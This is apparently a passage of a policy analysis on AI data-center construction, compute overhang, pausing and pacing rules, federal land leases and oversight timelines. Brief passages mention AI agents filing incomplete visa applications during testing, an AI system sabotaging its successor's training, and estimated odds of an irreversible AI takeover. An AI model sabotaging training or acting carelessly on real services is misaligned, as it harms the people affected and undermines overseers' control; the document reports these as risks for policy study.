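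Alignment research can also advance capabilities, which slightly weakens the case for safety compute. In Gan's scenario, moving research compute to safety for a year lowers the risk by about 55 points. If a fifth of safety compute also advanced capabilities, the reduction would be about 49 points.

### Compute overhang

Compute overhang is the argument most often used against slowing AI. If developers held back while chips accumulated, someone could later use all the chips at once, and capability would jump before anyone had learned to handle the steps in between. Sam Altman made an influential version of this argument in OpenAI's February 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and Beyond*. He preferred powerful AI to arrive early and improve slowly, because fewer spare chips would exist, progress after that point would be more gradual, and researchers would have time to find safety problems in practice.

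A year later, Altman tried to raise $7 trillion. Critics, including the journalist Garrison Lovely, argued that the plan undercut OpenAI's own safety strategy. Starting early makes progress smoother only if compute is scarce at the time, and Altman was trying to end the scarcity.

OpenAI could correctly answer that developers would use the new chips as they arrived, so no overhang would form. But the chips would still speed up progress, and in 2023 Altman also valued slow progress after powerful AI arrives. His essay supports using existing chips without delay, but it gives no reason to have more of them sooner, so supporters of Stargate or federal permits can't use it to justify a faster buildout.

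Carlsmith describes a related worry, that restraint might build up AI progress that society has not adapted to. A company that trained strong models but didn't release them would create this kind of overhang even if all its chips were in use.

Whether a slowdown creates a compute overhang depends on what slows. If a government slows data-center construction, fewer chips exist and no surplus builds up, but the effect arrives late because campuses already under way will keep opening for two or three years. Customers and safety researchers also get fewer chips. If a developer slows training, the effect is immediate, but its stock of chips keeps growing in the meantime.

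Anthropic's delay is a small example of slowing training. Epoch AI estimates that the company's compute spending grows about fourfold a year, and at that rate its compute would grow about 17 percent during the six-week delay. If the postponed training run would have taken three months and Anthropic used all of the extra compute on it, the run would take about two weeks less, recovering a third of the delay, and Anthropic would still have the safety work done in the meantime.

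### When chips built during a pause help

Gan's equations describe the same effect over a longer pause. Suppose a developer stops capability research for a year at the start of the final stretch while its compute quadruples. It can then repeat its original path exactly, a year late, with one-eighth of its compute instead of half, because one-eighth of the new amount equals half of the old. The other seven-eighths are free for safety and customers. If the developer instead went back to using half of its compute for capability research, it would catch up.

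The table compares these choices with a pause in which construction stops too.

| During the year | Afterwards | Compute left for safety and customers | Delay at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability research stops, chips keep arriving | developer repeats its old path with one-eighth of its compute | seven-eighths | 12 months |
| Capability research stops, chips keep arriving | developer returns to using half | half | 5.2 months |
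| Capability research and construction both stop | developer repeats its old path with half of its compute | half | 12 months |

Chips built during a pause help when the developer repeats its old path. If it puts all the spare compute into safety, it learns 2.59 times as fast as usual, compared with 2.08 times if construction had also stopped. Diminishing returns limit this gain to about a quarter. The chips also let the developer serve customers while it does safety work, which makes a long pause easier to afford.

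If the developer returns to using half its compute, the chips let it make up most of the delay. It passes each level of capability twice as fast as before when it resumes, and is still 35 percent faster at the end. The final system arrives only 5.2 months late, so alignment researchers lose 6.8 of the 12 months they seemed to have gained. They also have less time with each new model than if nobody had paused.

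Gan finds that catching up does not necessarily add danger overall. Even if safety research achieves nothing, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk of catastrophe by 4.7 points, because the developer spends the pause with a fairly safe model and then spends less time with each dangerous one. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk, because the developer spends it with a dangerous model.

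This result assumes that the hazard of each step doesn't grow with speed, which Altman disputed in 2023. If people catch fewer problems when models arrive twice as fast, each step becomes more dangerous and a pause could backfire. Gan acknowledges this, and notes that the AI Futures Project has warned of a very fast takeoff if an international pause ended with large stocks of unused chips. Software-driven acceleration would make the catch-up even faster.

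Whether chips built during a pause help therefore depends on whether something limits capability research once the pause ends. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example of a limit that reduces capability research from 66 to 20 percent of a developer's compute. In Gan's scenario, a developer coming out of a year's pause needs only 12.5 percent of its compute to keep pace with its original path, so at 20 percent it could still advance faster than on that path.

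A government programme that opens a campus early adds to an overhang only briefly. Suppose a pause began on the day the running example's campus opened. If the pause ended within a year, the developer would have about 10 percent more compute than without the programme, and would then do research about 5 percent faster. If the pause lasted longer than a year, the campus would have opened by its end even without the programme, so the programme would have added nothing to the overhang.

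## Keeping oversight in step with construction

Alignment researchers can use any extra month, but regulators work to fixed dates. Legislators set the date a law takes effect long in advance, and an agency can't hire until it has money. A programme that speeds up construction brings forward the opening dates of data centers but not the regulators' dates. An assessor can estimate how much oversight is lost by comparing the two schedules.

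### Two calendars

The table lists the main new duties on frontier developers alongside the large sites from earlier sections. The construction dates are mostly Epoch AI's estimates. The accord's dates come from *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026), a Czech report on talks between the companies and American officials.

| Date | Oversight | Construction |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | European Commission can enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models | most of Abilene already running |
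| End of 2026 | companies in the White House accord are to have internal safety teams and outside auditors | Abilene complete, 1.2 GW |
| January 2027 | New York's law on frontier developers takes effect; the accord's independent committee is to meet by the 31st | |
| August 2027 | | first building in Shackelford County |
| 2028 | Illinois starts to require audits | first 800 MW at Portsmouth; Shackelford, Milam, Port Washington and Saline complete, 5.9 GW together |
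| End of 2028 or later | | Santa Teresa, 2.45 GW |
| 2031–2032 | | Paducah, 1.8 GW, and the last of Portsmouth's 10 GW |

The European, New York and Illinois duties are law, whereas the accord is a single page that six companies signed voluntarily and nobody can enforce. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes internal controls on dangerous capabilities, an internal team to check that the controls work, outside audits, and a committee to oversee the whole arrangement. The law firm Arnold & Porter points out in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that such promises can come to shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed.

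Federal duties may follow. The administration's Super Intelligence Force has until about 1 February 2027, 120 days from 4 October 2026, to make recommendations. Its head, Jay Clayton, says it is considering mandatory incident reports, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). One reason is that Anthropic's AI agents filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a State Department website during testing.

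On paper, the laws are ahead of construction. The sites in the table should add about 10 GW by the end of 2028, and every site except Abilene opens after New York's law takes effect.

Suppose a programme opens one of the 2028 campuses a year early, so that it starts before the Illinois audits instead of after them. Oversight would lose much less than a year, because the loss depends on when the models arrive, and the running example's campus brought those forward by only about 0.8 months. If a developer releases a major model every four months, that shift means a one-in-five chance that one extra model comes out before any given duty begins. In the earlier illustration, policies that sustained fourfold growth in compute brought models forward by ten months, which is enough for two or three extra models.

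The calendar also leaves out models that developers train at existing sites. OpenAI already had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, and it trained GPT-5.5 when only two buildings at Abilene were running. Opening dates are therefore a poor guide to what next year's models can do. They also matter little to the laws in the table, which apply to developers. The European rules cover any general-purpose model a company offers in the EU, wherever the company trained it. A duty that begins at release does not cover a model that a company uses only internally, which is how a developer would use AI to speed up its own research.

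### Evaluators, access and locks

Once a law takes effect, officials are allowed to act, but they also need people who can test a model, access to the model before release, and some assurance that nobody has stolen it.

The American government's AI evaluator is a small unit of the Commerce Department. It began as the AI Safety Institute, and *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (U.S. Department of Commerce) announced its conversion into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because the administration now calls AI "super intelligence". *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (Associated Press, ABC News, 2026) reports that it gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The British institute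 therefore gets around $80 million, but it has no legal power to demand a model from an American company.

The American center's budget has been flat for three fiscal years, FedScoop reports. If OpenAI's compute grew 2.2-fold a year over that time, the budget fell to about a fifth of its former size relative to that compute. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts the center's operating budget at $15 million and still calls it too small. At an assumed $300,000 per specialist, $10 million would pay for 33 specialists and no computing. The same sum would instead buy about 320 H100-equivalents at Abilene's cost.

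A House bill would raise the figure to $20 million, and its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the center needs closer to $100 million. The president's 2027 budget request would cut funding for the center's parent agency, NIST, as Government Executive reported in *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump's FY27 budget* (2026). Congress will probably change the request.

The center also has problems besides money. Its director lost his job within days of being hired in April 2026, and his replacement resigned after a few months. Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to the White House in June about reports that officials had told the center to stop publishing its test results. In October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the center's senior officials would move there. Some people in the field expect the move to bring more influence and funding, while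 critics fear that officials will soften findings to suit the industry. If the test results stay secret, outsiders can't tell which has happened.

Evaluators also depend on companies for access. In June 2026 Trump set up a voluntary scheme under which the government examines frontier models before release. The Federation of American Scientists, in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), objects that safety claims still rest entirely on tests run by the companies themselves or by assessors they choose. It proposes an independent body to accredit and fund assessors. The same objection applies to the accord's outside auditors if the companies pick them.

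A thief can run a copied model on any suitable chips, beyond the reach of every duty in the table. Putting a data center on a military base offers less protection than it seems to. The Air Force has offered private developers more than 3,000 acres on five bases, and Defense One's *The Air Force wants to put private AI data centers* (2025) describes the security worries that followed. The service says in its *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions* (U.S. Air Force) that it will try to move the fence so that the data center has a separate entrance. Construction crews and operators would have to meet the base's security requirements only if that proves impossible.

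### Executive Order 14141

The United States has tried to tie oversight to construction. Six days before leaving office, President Biden signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). It offered to lease federal land for frontier AI data centers, meaning sites able to develop a model at least as good as the best at the time, and it attached duties to the leases.

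The schedule was aggressive. The Defense and Energy departments each had until the end of February 2025 to find at least three sites, if possible. They were to invite bids by the end of March, pick winners by the end of June, and aim for construction to begin by 1 January 2026 and full operation by the end of 2027. Two years from the start of construction to full operation is among the fastest times builders have since achieved for a gigawatt of capacity.

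Bidders had to describe the frontier training they planned to do at the site and the security measures they would use. The leases were then to impose these main duties:

- **Security.** Developers would follow federal standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security. The standards would protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and the thing a thief would want to copy.
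- **Model evaluation.** Owners and operators would sign a memorandum of understanding with the AI Safety Institute for joint research and testing. It would cover models "developed, acquired, modified, run, or stored at the site".
- **Cost.** Developers would pay for everything, including environmental reviews, new transmission lines, decommissioning and rent at fair market value.
- **Clean power.** By the time a data center ran, its developer had to have procured enough new clean generation to match its electricity use hour by hour. Nuclear, geothermal, wind and solar all counted, as did gas plants that captured at least 90 percent of their carbon dioxide.

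Developers could not have met the hourly rule by buying solar credits in summer to cover winter nights. The leases would also have limited foreign investment, granted the government access to models for national security, required plans to offer spare computing to small firms, and pushed developers towards American-made chips.

The evaluation clause covered models run at a site, wherever they were trained. A developer that used federal land only to serve customers would therefore have opened its main public model to testing. But a memorandum of understanding is only a promise to cooperate, and the clause gave the institute no right to delay a release. A developer could also avoid the clause for its newest model by running it only on private land.

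The order also set the deadline for rules on protecting computing hardware at 14 January 2026, two weeks after the target date for starting construction, so builders might have poured foundations before they knew what the rules required.

The Energy Department published a request for information in April 2025, and Trump revoked the order on 23 July, 190 days after Biden signed it. The department first invited bids in September, so none of the developers at its sites ever took on the order's terms, and those terms were never tested.

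### What disappeared and what survived

Executive Order 14318 repealed its predecessor in one sentence. According to its text in the Federal Register, the order offers finance and land without requiring model evaluation, weight security or clean power, so any such requirements must now come from individual bids and leases.

Two law firms have described the Energy Department's terms. *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers* (McDonald, Greenberg and colleagues, 2025) covers Idaho National Laboratory, and Perkins Coie's *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-located Power* compares the department's first four sites. The table sets their accounts, and the Air Force's, beside the two orders.

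| Duty in Order 14141 | Order 14318 | Bids and leases since |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation agreement with the AI Safety Institute | none | no mention |
| Security standards that protect model weights | general references to national security and base protection | security evaluation before a Savannah River lease, scope unstated |
| New clean power, matched hourly | none; eligible suppliers include gas and coal equipment | new generation required, but gas qualifies |
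| Developer pays all costs | loans, grants and tax incentives possible | survives for land; federal loans available separately |
| Limits on foreign capital | none | reported for Oak Ridge |
| Spare computing for small firms | none | no mention; Idaho bidders *may* offer computing to the department |
| Government access to models | none | no mention; Air Force neither requires nor guarantees its own use |
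| American-made chips | none | no mention |
| Full operation by the end of 2027 | none | 18 to 42 months for development and construction |

The foreign-ownership entry is based on a procurement listing by Sweetspot, which is weak evidence. The security evaluation at Savannah River comes from NNSA (2026), the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency, and could be more about the neighbouring weapons site than anything inside the computers.

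The surviving duties mostly protect the landlord and the neighbours, while those that were dropped include the ones that dealt with what the AI might do. Developers must build, run and dismantle their projects at their own expense, on land they lease "as is, where is". The law that lets the U.S. Air Force lease land requires it to charge at least fair market value, and the Air Force also wants first refusal on a developer's power if the grid fails. At Oak Ridge, the Energy Department listed harms for bidders to consider, including higher household power bills, a less stable grid and strain on the water supply, according to FedScoop's *Energy seeks proposals for AI data centers at Oak Ridge*.

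The Trump order probably saved time by dropping the clean-power rule. Paducah will get 2 GW of new gas-fired power, as the American Nuclear Society reports in *Private-sector data center plans advance for Paducah and Savannah River sites*, and matching that hour by hour with new clean plants would have been slow. The order also dropped the evaluation agreement, but this did not speed up construction, because signing it would have taken lawyers a few weeks while other people cleared the land.

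### Conditions a government could attach

A developer will accept a condition if the help is worth more to it than the condition costs. Crusoe paid at least $8 billion extra per gigawatt for gas-powered data centers to avoid grid queues of two to seven years. That is roughly $95 million to $330 million for each month that a gigawatt opens sooner. At that rate, opening a 2 GW campus a year early might be worth $2.3 billion to $8 billion to its owner. The true figure is probably lower, because Crusoe also got a power plant for its money.

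How much security standards delay construction depends on when the agency publishes them. A developer that has the standard before it designs the building may lose a few weeks, whereas one that gets it halfway through construction could lose months. The landlord agency would check compliance, and RAND recommends that the government first write formal guidelines on who is responsible for security at shared sites. A standard for one campus would not protect copies of the model weights on servers elsewhere, so it would have to cover the developer's other sites too. Inspectors would probably also have a lot to check, given Anthropic's 18,000 fixes.

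**Reports of large training runs** would not delay construction at all, since a developer can write them while it builds. The difficulty is deciding which runs to report. Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump also revoked, used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The full Abilene campus, running at a quarter of its peak speed, would pass that in about 55 hours:

1.02 million × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.25 ≈ 5 × 10²⁰ operations a second

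10²⁶ ÷ (5 × 10²⁰) ≈ 200,000 seconds

Quarterly reports would arrive long after a model was trained, so developers would have to report their plans. One campus could also complete more than 150 such training runs a year, enough to overwhelm the officials who read the reports. The Commerce Department could check reports against a site's chip count and electricity use, which would show the most computing the site could have done but not how the developer had divided it. A developer could stay under the threshold by splitting a run into stages. Even honest reports can be misleading, because a stronger model may come from a smaller final run, as GPT-5 probably did.

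**Evaluator access** doesn't slow construction either, but it can delay releases if the evaluators are short of staff. If six developers each released three major models a year and the center could test one a month, it would fall six models behind every year. A fee of one-thousandth of a project's cost could pay for more testers. Portsmouth's 10 GW would cost roughly $260 billion at Abilene's price per gigawatt, so the fee would raise about $260 million, 26 times the center's present annual budget. Congress would have to let the center keep the money. The condition can also fail quietly if the developer shows testers a weaker version of the model, or if the center finds a problem and nobody has the power to act on it.

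**Chips that let inspectors verify their use** would take longest. Such a chip, or the equipment around it, would keep a tamper-resistant record of how much computing it did and of what kind, which an inspector could read without seeing the developer's secrets. Satellites can't supply this information, and countries would need it before they could trust each other to slow down. If this requires new hardware, a government would have to wait for a new generation of chips. That might suit Santa Teresa, which should open with a later generation, but a site due in 2027 would have to be delayed or refitted. The inspectors would need technical skills that few governments have. Owners have physical control of the chips and might tamper with them, and a flaw in the verification feature could let in the thieves that the security standards are meant to keep out.

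**A reserved share of compute** for public safety research does not delay a site's opening, but it reduces the developer's revenue. One percent of Abilene would be about 10,000 H100-equivalents, with a capital cost of around $310 million. The Energy Department already allots time on its supercomputers to outside scientists and could do the same here. But a developer could hand over its oldest chips, or only the hours when customer demand is low. Researchers could also get plenty of chips but no strong model to study. A better condition would supply both, since the automated alignment experiment in August needed very little computing but a very capable model.

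Developers can avoid all of these conditions by building on private land, as Stargate's developers did at Abilene. Strict terms on federal land alone would therefore bind only developers who had few alternatives or didn't mind the terms. The government could instead offer a company help at one site in return for conditions that cover its models at every site. Few companies would accept that in exchange for land, but some might in exchange for getting power a year sooner.

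Grid access is worth more to developers, but it is hard to attach AI rules to it. FERC has already rejected a plan for large users partly because it intruded on the states' authority, and a power regulator would have an even weaker legal case for requiring tests of AI models. Congress would probably have to act. Loans look more promising, since a lender can enforce its terms until the borrower repays. The Energy Department encourages its tenants to apply for federal loans but keeps those applications separate from the lease, and it could link the two.

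The government has the most leverage before it signs a lease. Savannah River and Paducah, 2.8 GW together, are therefore better places to start than Portsmouth, which already has a lease and a tenant.

### Whether large sites are easier to supervise

Supporters of a buildout can argue that it helps regulators by putting compute in a few very large places. Anyone can find a gigawatt campus on a satellite image. It has one owner, one fence and a small number of power connections, and its operator can afford a security team. Concentration also reduces the number of inspectors needed. Portsmouth's 10 GW would fill 400 sites of 25 MW, the size OpenAI and Anthropic have also been looking for. If two inspectors visited each small site for a week twice a year, the visits would take 1,600 person-weeks, or about 35 full-time inspectors, more than the American center's whole budget would pay for. Portsmouth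 might need a permanent team of five.

This argument works only if the large campus replaces small ones. In the running example, half of the early campus's chips would otherwise have run at the same developer's other sites, so moving them does concentrate compute, but the other half are additional. A programme that adds a campus and leaves every existing site open increases the number of sites to inspect.

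Inspecting data centers is also an indirect way to supervise models. A visitor can't see what a campus is running, and a developer can test new algorithms at a small site and use the results at a large one. The number of evaluators needed depends on the number of developers and models, not the number of sites, because one agreement with OpenAI could cover everything it runs. If software improvements begin to accelerate AI progress, the most important work might need only a modest share of a developer's chips.

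Concentration brings dangers as well. A single campus is a better target for thieves or saboteurs, and for the strikes that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. A government that depends on one company's campus may also struggle to shut it down. The Biden order leaned against relying on one company. It told officials to consult the attorney general about competition, to consider whether a bidder already had a federal site, and to choose at least one consortium of smaller organisations if a qualified one applied.

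Large sites help most with physical oversight duties, such as guarding model weights, counting chips and installing verification equipment. They make little difference to model testing, and money for testing would do more good if spent centrally than at the sites.

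## Choosing whether to speed up, redirect or slow construction

A government has to decide whether to help before it can attach conditions to that help. It could speed up all construction, steer it towards chosen countries, let companies build freely but limit how they use the compute, or slow construction. Slowing construction has gained support since the midterm elections of November 2026, and some of the newest arguments for speeding it up were made in response.

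### Speeding up everything

Congress is considering a bill that would speed up energy and infrastructure projects by shortening federal reviews. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act would also make AI companies pay for the power and grid improvements that their data centers need. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance it, as Greenwood (2026) reported in *Senators who voted against data centers paying own energy bills*. The vote only opened debate, so the bill could still fail.

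Lacalle (2026), in *Data Center Moratorium Madness Is Beijing's Biggest Gift*, argues that in a technology race, how fast a country adds compute matters more than how much it already has. China lacks advanced chips because of American export controls, while the United States lacks power and political consent. A moratorium would worsen the American shortage while Chinese chipmakers caught up. He estimates that a 100 MW data center takes less than 12 months to build in China, about 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany.

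His own figures weaken the argument. He calculates that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, and that the American share of new compute rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026. So the United States was pulling ahead on the measure he considers decisive, even though, by his count, local opposition blocked or delayed $198 billion of American projects in the same six months. His figures for Chinese construction are weak evidence about AI, because a lack of buildings is not what holds China back.

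Lacalle also considers only the danger from rivals. His conclusion would be the same whether misalignment was unlikely or almost certain, so it can't help a government that has to allow for both dangers.

### Steering construction towards democracies

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that democracies should host most of the world's AI compute. It argues that the buildout as a whole need not speed up, as long as democracies gain ground relative to other countries. A host country can tax, inspect and regulate a data center in ways that a distant customer can't. The paper also predicts that authoritarian governments would hide failures, as the Soviet Union did at Chernobyl, and that a clear democratic lead would relieve the pressure on democracies to cut corners on safety.

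The paper models the finances of a 100 MW data center in ten countries to find out what attracts developers. The model covers construction, chips, electricity, taxes and revenue over 12 years, plus the value of the business at the end. In the model, an American site is worth about $10 billion. The table shows the loss when one assumption changes.

| Change to the American site | Loss in value |
|---|---|
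| opens 18 months late | $877 million |
| opens a year late | $543 million |
| electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| opens six months late | $353 million |
| typical state tax breaks disappear | $338 million |
| opens three months late | $178 million |
| 20 percent tariff on servers from Taiwan, with buyers bearing 60 percent of it | $172 million |

How soon a site gets power matters more than energy prices and taxes. Chips and other computing equipment make up 70 to 80 percent of the capital cost and are priced similarly everywhere, while electricity costs less than 5 percent of an American site's revenue. The site earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity, so a year's delay postpones about $2.4 billion of revenue. The loss is much smaller, because the site still earns most of that revenue later.

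The individual figures are less reliable than their order. The first six months of delay cost $353 million, the next six $190 million and the six after that $334 million, and nothing in the argument explains why the middle period costs so much less. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put more weight on the trends than on any one number. They also note that 100 MW is no longer large enough for frontier training.

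Even so, the estimate matters for bargaining. If the value scales with size, opening a 2 GW campus a year early is worth about $10.9 billion to its owner, more than the $2.3 billion to $8 billion estimated from Crusoe's spending on gas plants. A government that can actually save a developer a year could ask for a lot in return.

The same model ranks the United States second for value, behind the United Arab Emirates. Getting from project approval to running chips takes about 22 months in the Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. The United States would rank first if its projects sped up by nine months, and fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, India and Canada, if they slowed by a year. A long war in the Gulf would put the Emirates sixth. Iran struck two Amazon data centers there in March 2026, which is one reason the paper warns against relying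 on Gulf states.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues advise governments to cut delays rather than spend money on a profitable industry. They propose fast-track reviews for projects that meet set criteria, and earlier grid connections for data centers that can cut their demand. They cite an International Energy Agency estimate that the United States and the EU could fit in about 110 GW of new data centers if the centers reduced their grid use 1 percent of the time. Allies could also screen each other's investments faster and give members of the coalition better access to chips.

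These measures can shift compute between countries or add to the world's total, depending on which input is scarcest. If chips are scarcest, more compute in one country means less elsewhere, and the total stays the same. If powered buildings are scarcest, a dozen democracies removing delays at once would speed up the whole buildout, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues say is unnecessary. Preferential access to chips is the only measure that clearly moves compute between countries.

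In the rivalry scenario, this option keeps much of the benefit of a faster buildout. In the misalignment scenario it does little, because a model trained in Finland is as dangerous as the same model trained in Texas. Safer development would have to come from host countries' rules, but the suggested criteria for fast-track reviews cover clean energy, grid costs, backup power and local benefits, not the AI itself. Common safety standards come later in the plan and are optional for governments.

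### Building freely while limiting use

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. According to the Institute for Progress, they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Pacing means using rules on how companies develop AI to slow the arrival of more capable models. The companies could meanwhile keep building data centers.

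Dario Amodei took up the idea in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for outside evaluators inside the companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. In January, Amodei had predicted that Anthropic might be only one to two years from AI that builds its successor without people. Another year or two would roughly double that time.

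The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August, sets out four rules that the US government could impose on American companies.

| Rule | What a company must do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | use compute only to serve outside customers | it can generate training data in advance for use after the pause |
| Minimum shares | give at least 70 percent of compute to outside customers and 25 percent to published safety research | an outside firm can produce training data and sell it back |
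| Older models only | use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier to help with AI research | auditors have to judge which activities count as AI research |
| Risk ceiling | stay below a set monthly risk of catastrophe, as outside assessors estimate it | assessors may be wrong, and companies will press them for low estimates |

The pause is a stopgap that needs almost no preparation. The government would then choose either the minimum shares or the older-models rule. The AI Futures Project considers the risk ceiling the best of the four options, but also the hardest to run and the easiest for a hostile government to use against a company it disliked.

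Reserving a minimum share of chips for safety research requires a way to distinguish that research from work that makes models stronger. The project would require companies to publish their code and results, so any capability research a company did with the reserved chips would help its competitors as much as itself. But a company might keep its best methods out of published work, which would make the safety research less relevant to its real models. The project would therefore start the safety share at about 5 percent and raise it to 25 percent once the arrangement worked.

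The older-models rule depends less on how chips are divided. It burdens a company little if AI barely speeds up research and heavily if software-driven acceleration is real, so people who doubt the acceleration have less reason to object. The rule also lets the public see each model before it helps build the next one, and delays the point at which an AI system could sabotage its successor's training.

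The project prefers to gain time late, when models are smart enough to help with safety work, so its main objection to fixed shares of compute is that they gain most of their time while models are still weak. In Gan's model, discussed earlier, an early pause is better because holding a dangerous model is itself risky. The two positions differ on how much a strong model helps safety research compared with the danger of holding it, and nobody has measured either.

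Construction still matters under these rules because the compute left for capability research grows with the developer's total. Suppose a developer uses half of its compute for capability research before the minimum shares take effect. The shares then limit that research to 5 percent, and the project assumes that spillovers from safety research are worth another 5 percent. The developer regains its old amount of effective capability compute once its total has grown fivefold, which takes 14 months if compute grows fourfold a year and 21 months if it grows 2.5-fold. A government that speeds up construction would have to tighten the shares sooner, and the project wants regulators to adjust them as they measure capabilities.

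The project's illustrative risk figures, which Gan's model reuses, cover the 18 months from automated coding to AI that outperforms the best human experts. By these figures, a risk ceiling would cut the chance of an irreversible AI takeover from 75 to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. The project gives no such figure for the other three rules.

The project translates 40 percent into an average risk of roughly 1 percent a month for each of three companies, which is right if the period still lasts 18 months. But a ceiling works partly by slowing companies down, and if the period lasted 30 months, the same total risk would allow each company only about 0.6 percent a month. Both figures are far higher than the American standard for aircraft, which allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

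The project expects that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, so American rules alone can gain only about that much time. If Amodei wants two years, the second would require China's cooperation. The project argues that slowing American development would slow China too, because Chinese developers would have weaker models to copy, and that the United States could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. Speeding up again would require chips, which is a reason to keep building data centers.

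Its members agree that strict pacing should begin at about the point where companies would rather fire all their software engineers than give up AI. Their median dates for reaching that point range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether to start strict pacing now, but all support a trial, such as a safety share of 5 to 20 percent.

### Building more while preparing to pace

IFP also supports pacing, but only if specified thresholds of risk are crossed. Companies would then move chips and staff from the most dangerous automated research to customers, new applications or safety work. It has five criteria for any policy adopted before then. The policy should:

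- target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
- avoid slowing the spread of existing AI;
- cost little, or bring other benefits, if the risks turn out to be low;
- avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage;
- avoid creating a regulator that somebody could easily misuse.

IFP objects that a ban on data centers would slow AI research but also take away compute that people could use to solve other problems. A ban would also weaken the American position in talks with China about managing AI risks. IFP worries that a frightened public will demand one if the government has no better policy ready.

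Two of its 23 recommendations therefore concern construction. Under the first, Congress would reform grid connections, permits and the approval of transmission lines, and share some of the early financial risk of new lines. Under the second, it would create industrial zones in communities that volunteer for them. Developers there would get faster permits in return for enforceable benefits such as guaranteed tax revenue, apprenticeships or school funding. They would also have to supply their own power and pay for grid upgrades.

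The power reforms may come too late for the problem IFP has in mind. A new transmission line takes about ten years on average to plan, permit and build, while leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have suggested that AI could do all of their AI research by 2028. Changes to grid connections could take effect sooner.

IFP's figures also suggest that construction is a weak way to extend the American lead over China. IFP estimates that the United States has about ten times China's AI compute and is about eight months ahead in capability. It estimates that raising the compute advantage to more than a hundred times, through tighter controls on chips and chipmaking machines, would add several months to the lead, and that stopping Chinese developers from copying American models would add about seven months. If a tenfold increase in the compute advantage adds five months, and equal percentage increases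 add equal time, then 10 percent more compute for every American developer adds about 0.2 months, or six days.

Preparation for pacing is much less advanced than construction. Fist, Khan and colleagues write in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that barely 50 people worldwide are working on ways to verify how others use their compute. They warn that without those tools, "pacing" could come to mean pausing. IFP wants a public–private consortium to build a fully verifiable data center, and a budget of at least $84 million a year for the government's AI testing center. Congress could fund the power lines but neglect the rest, and this option would then speed up everything.

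### Slowing construction itself

Outsiders can check a ban on construction more easily than rules on how compute is used. Satellite images show whether anyone is pouring foundations, but not whether a company uses 5 percent or 50 percent of its compute for capability research. The table gives the main proposals as they stood in November 2026.

| Where | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Congress | Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez | introduced, with more Democrats calling for a moratorium since the midterms |
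| Congress | bills against data centers on federal or public land | House Republicans blocked one from July; a new one followed on 11 November |
| New York | one-year moratorium | governor has announced it |
| Texas | August pause on grid approvals, later a halt to some permits | permits for gas plants resumed in November; governor-elect plans a new halt |
| Fourteen states, by IFP's count | statewide moratoria | under consideration |
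| Towns and counties | local bans and limits | hundreds in force |

A federal moratorium has support in both parties. Leading and incoming House Democrats called for one on 17 November, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). The Republican senator Josh Hawley called for one a week earlier and urged his party to act before it lost its majority, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). But Democrats will hold only 56 Senate seats from January 2027, and a bill normally needs 60 votes to advance. President Trump could also veto it. A national moratorium is therefore unlikely before 2029 unless Republican opinion changes a great deal.

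The land bills are narrower and have a better chance of affecting federal programmes. American Journal News' *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* (2026) reports that the incoming chair of the Senate energy committee, Catherine Cortez Masto, is working on one. A law that covered all federal land could stop the projects at Savannah River and Paducah, where the Energy Department had not announced a signed lease. A law that covered only land used for hunting, hiking and grazing would not affect them. A president could veto these bills too, but Congress could attach such a limit to a spending bill that the administration needs.

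The Texas pause is the largest test so far. Governor Greg Abbott's August audit came with a pause on grid approvals for data centers of 75 MW or more, and a halt to environmental permits followed in September. Lacalle calculates that this put almost 20 percent of planned American capacity at risk of delay. That probably overstates the effect, since most of the requests waiting in Texas were for speculative projects that were unlikely to be built. Governor-elect Hinojosa's own pause would last until the state has better safeguards for residents, according to UA.News' *Senator Sanders calls on US to impose moratorium on data centers*, which cites *The Guardian*.

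Most very large sites have so far avoided being contested, blocked or cancelled. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data centers near you* (2026) uses Epoch AI's data to map 76 that are operating and 20 under construction. It adds only eight contested, blocked or cancelled projects, from a hand-checked list that is surely incomplete. A moratorium on new sites would leave the 96 already operating or under construction largely unaffected, so it would affect compute only after two or three years.

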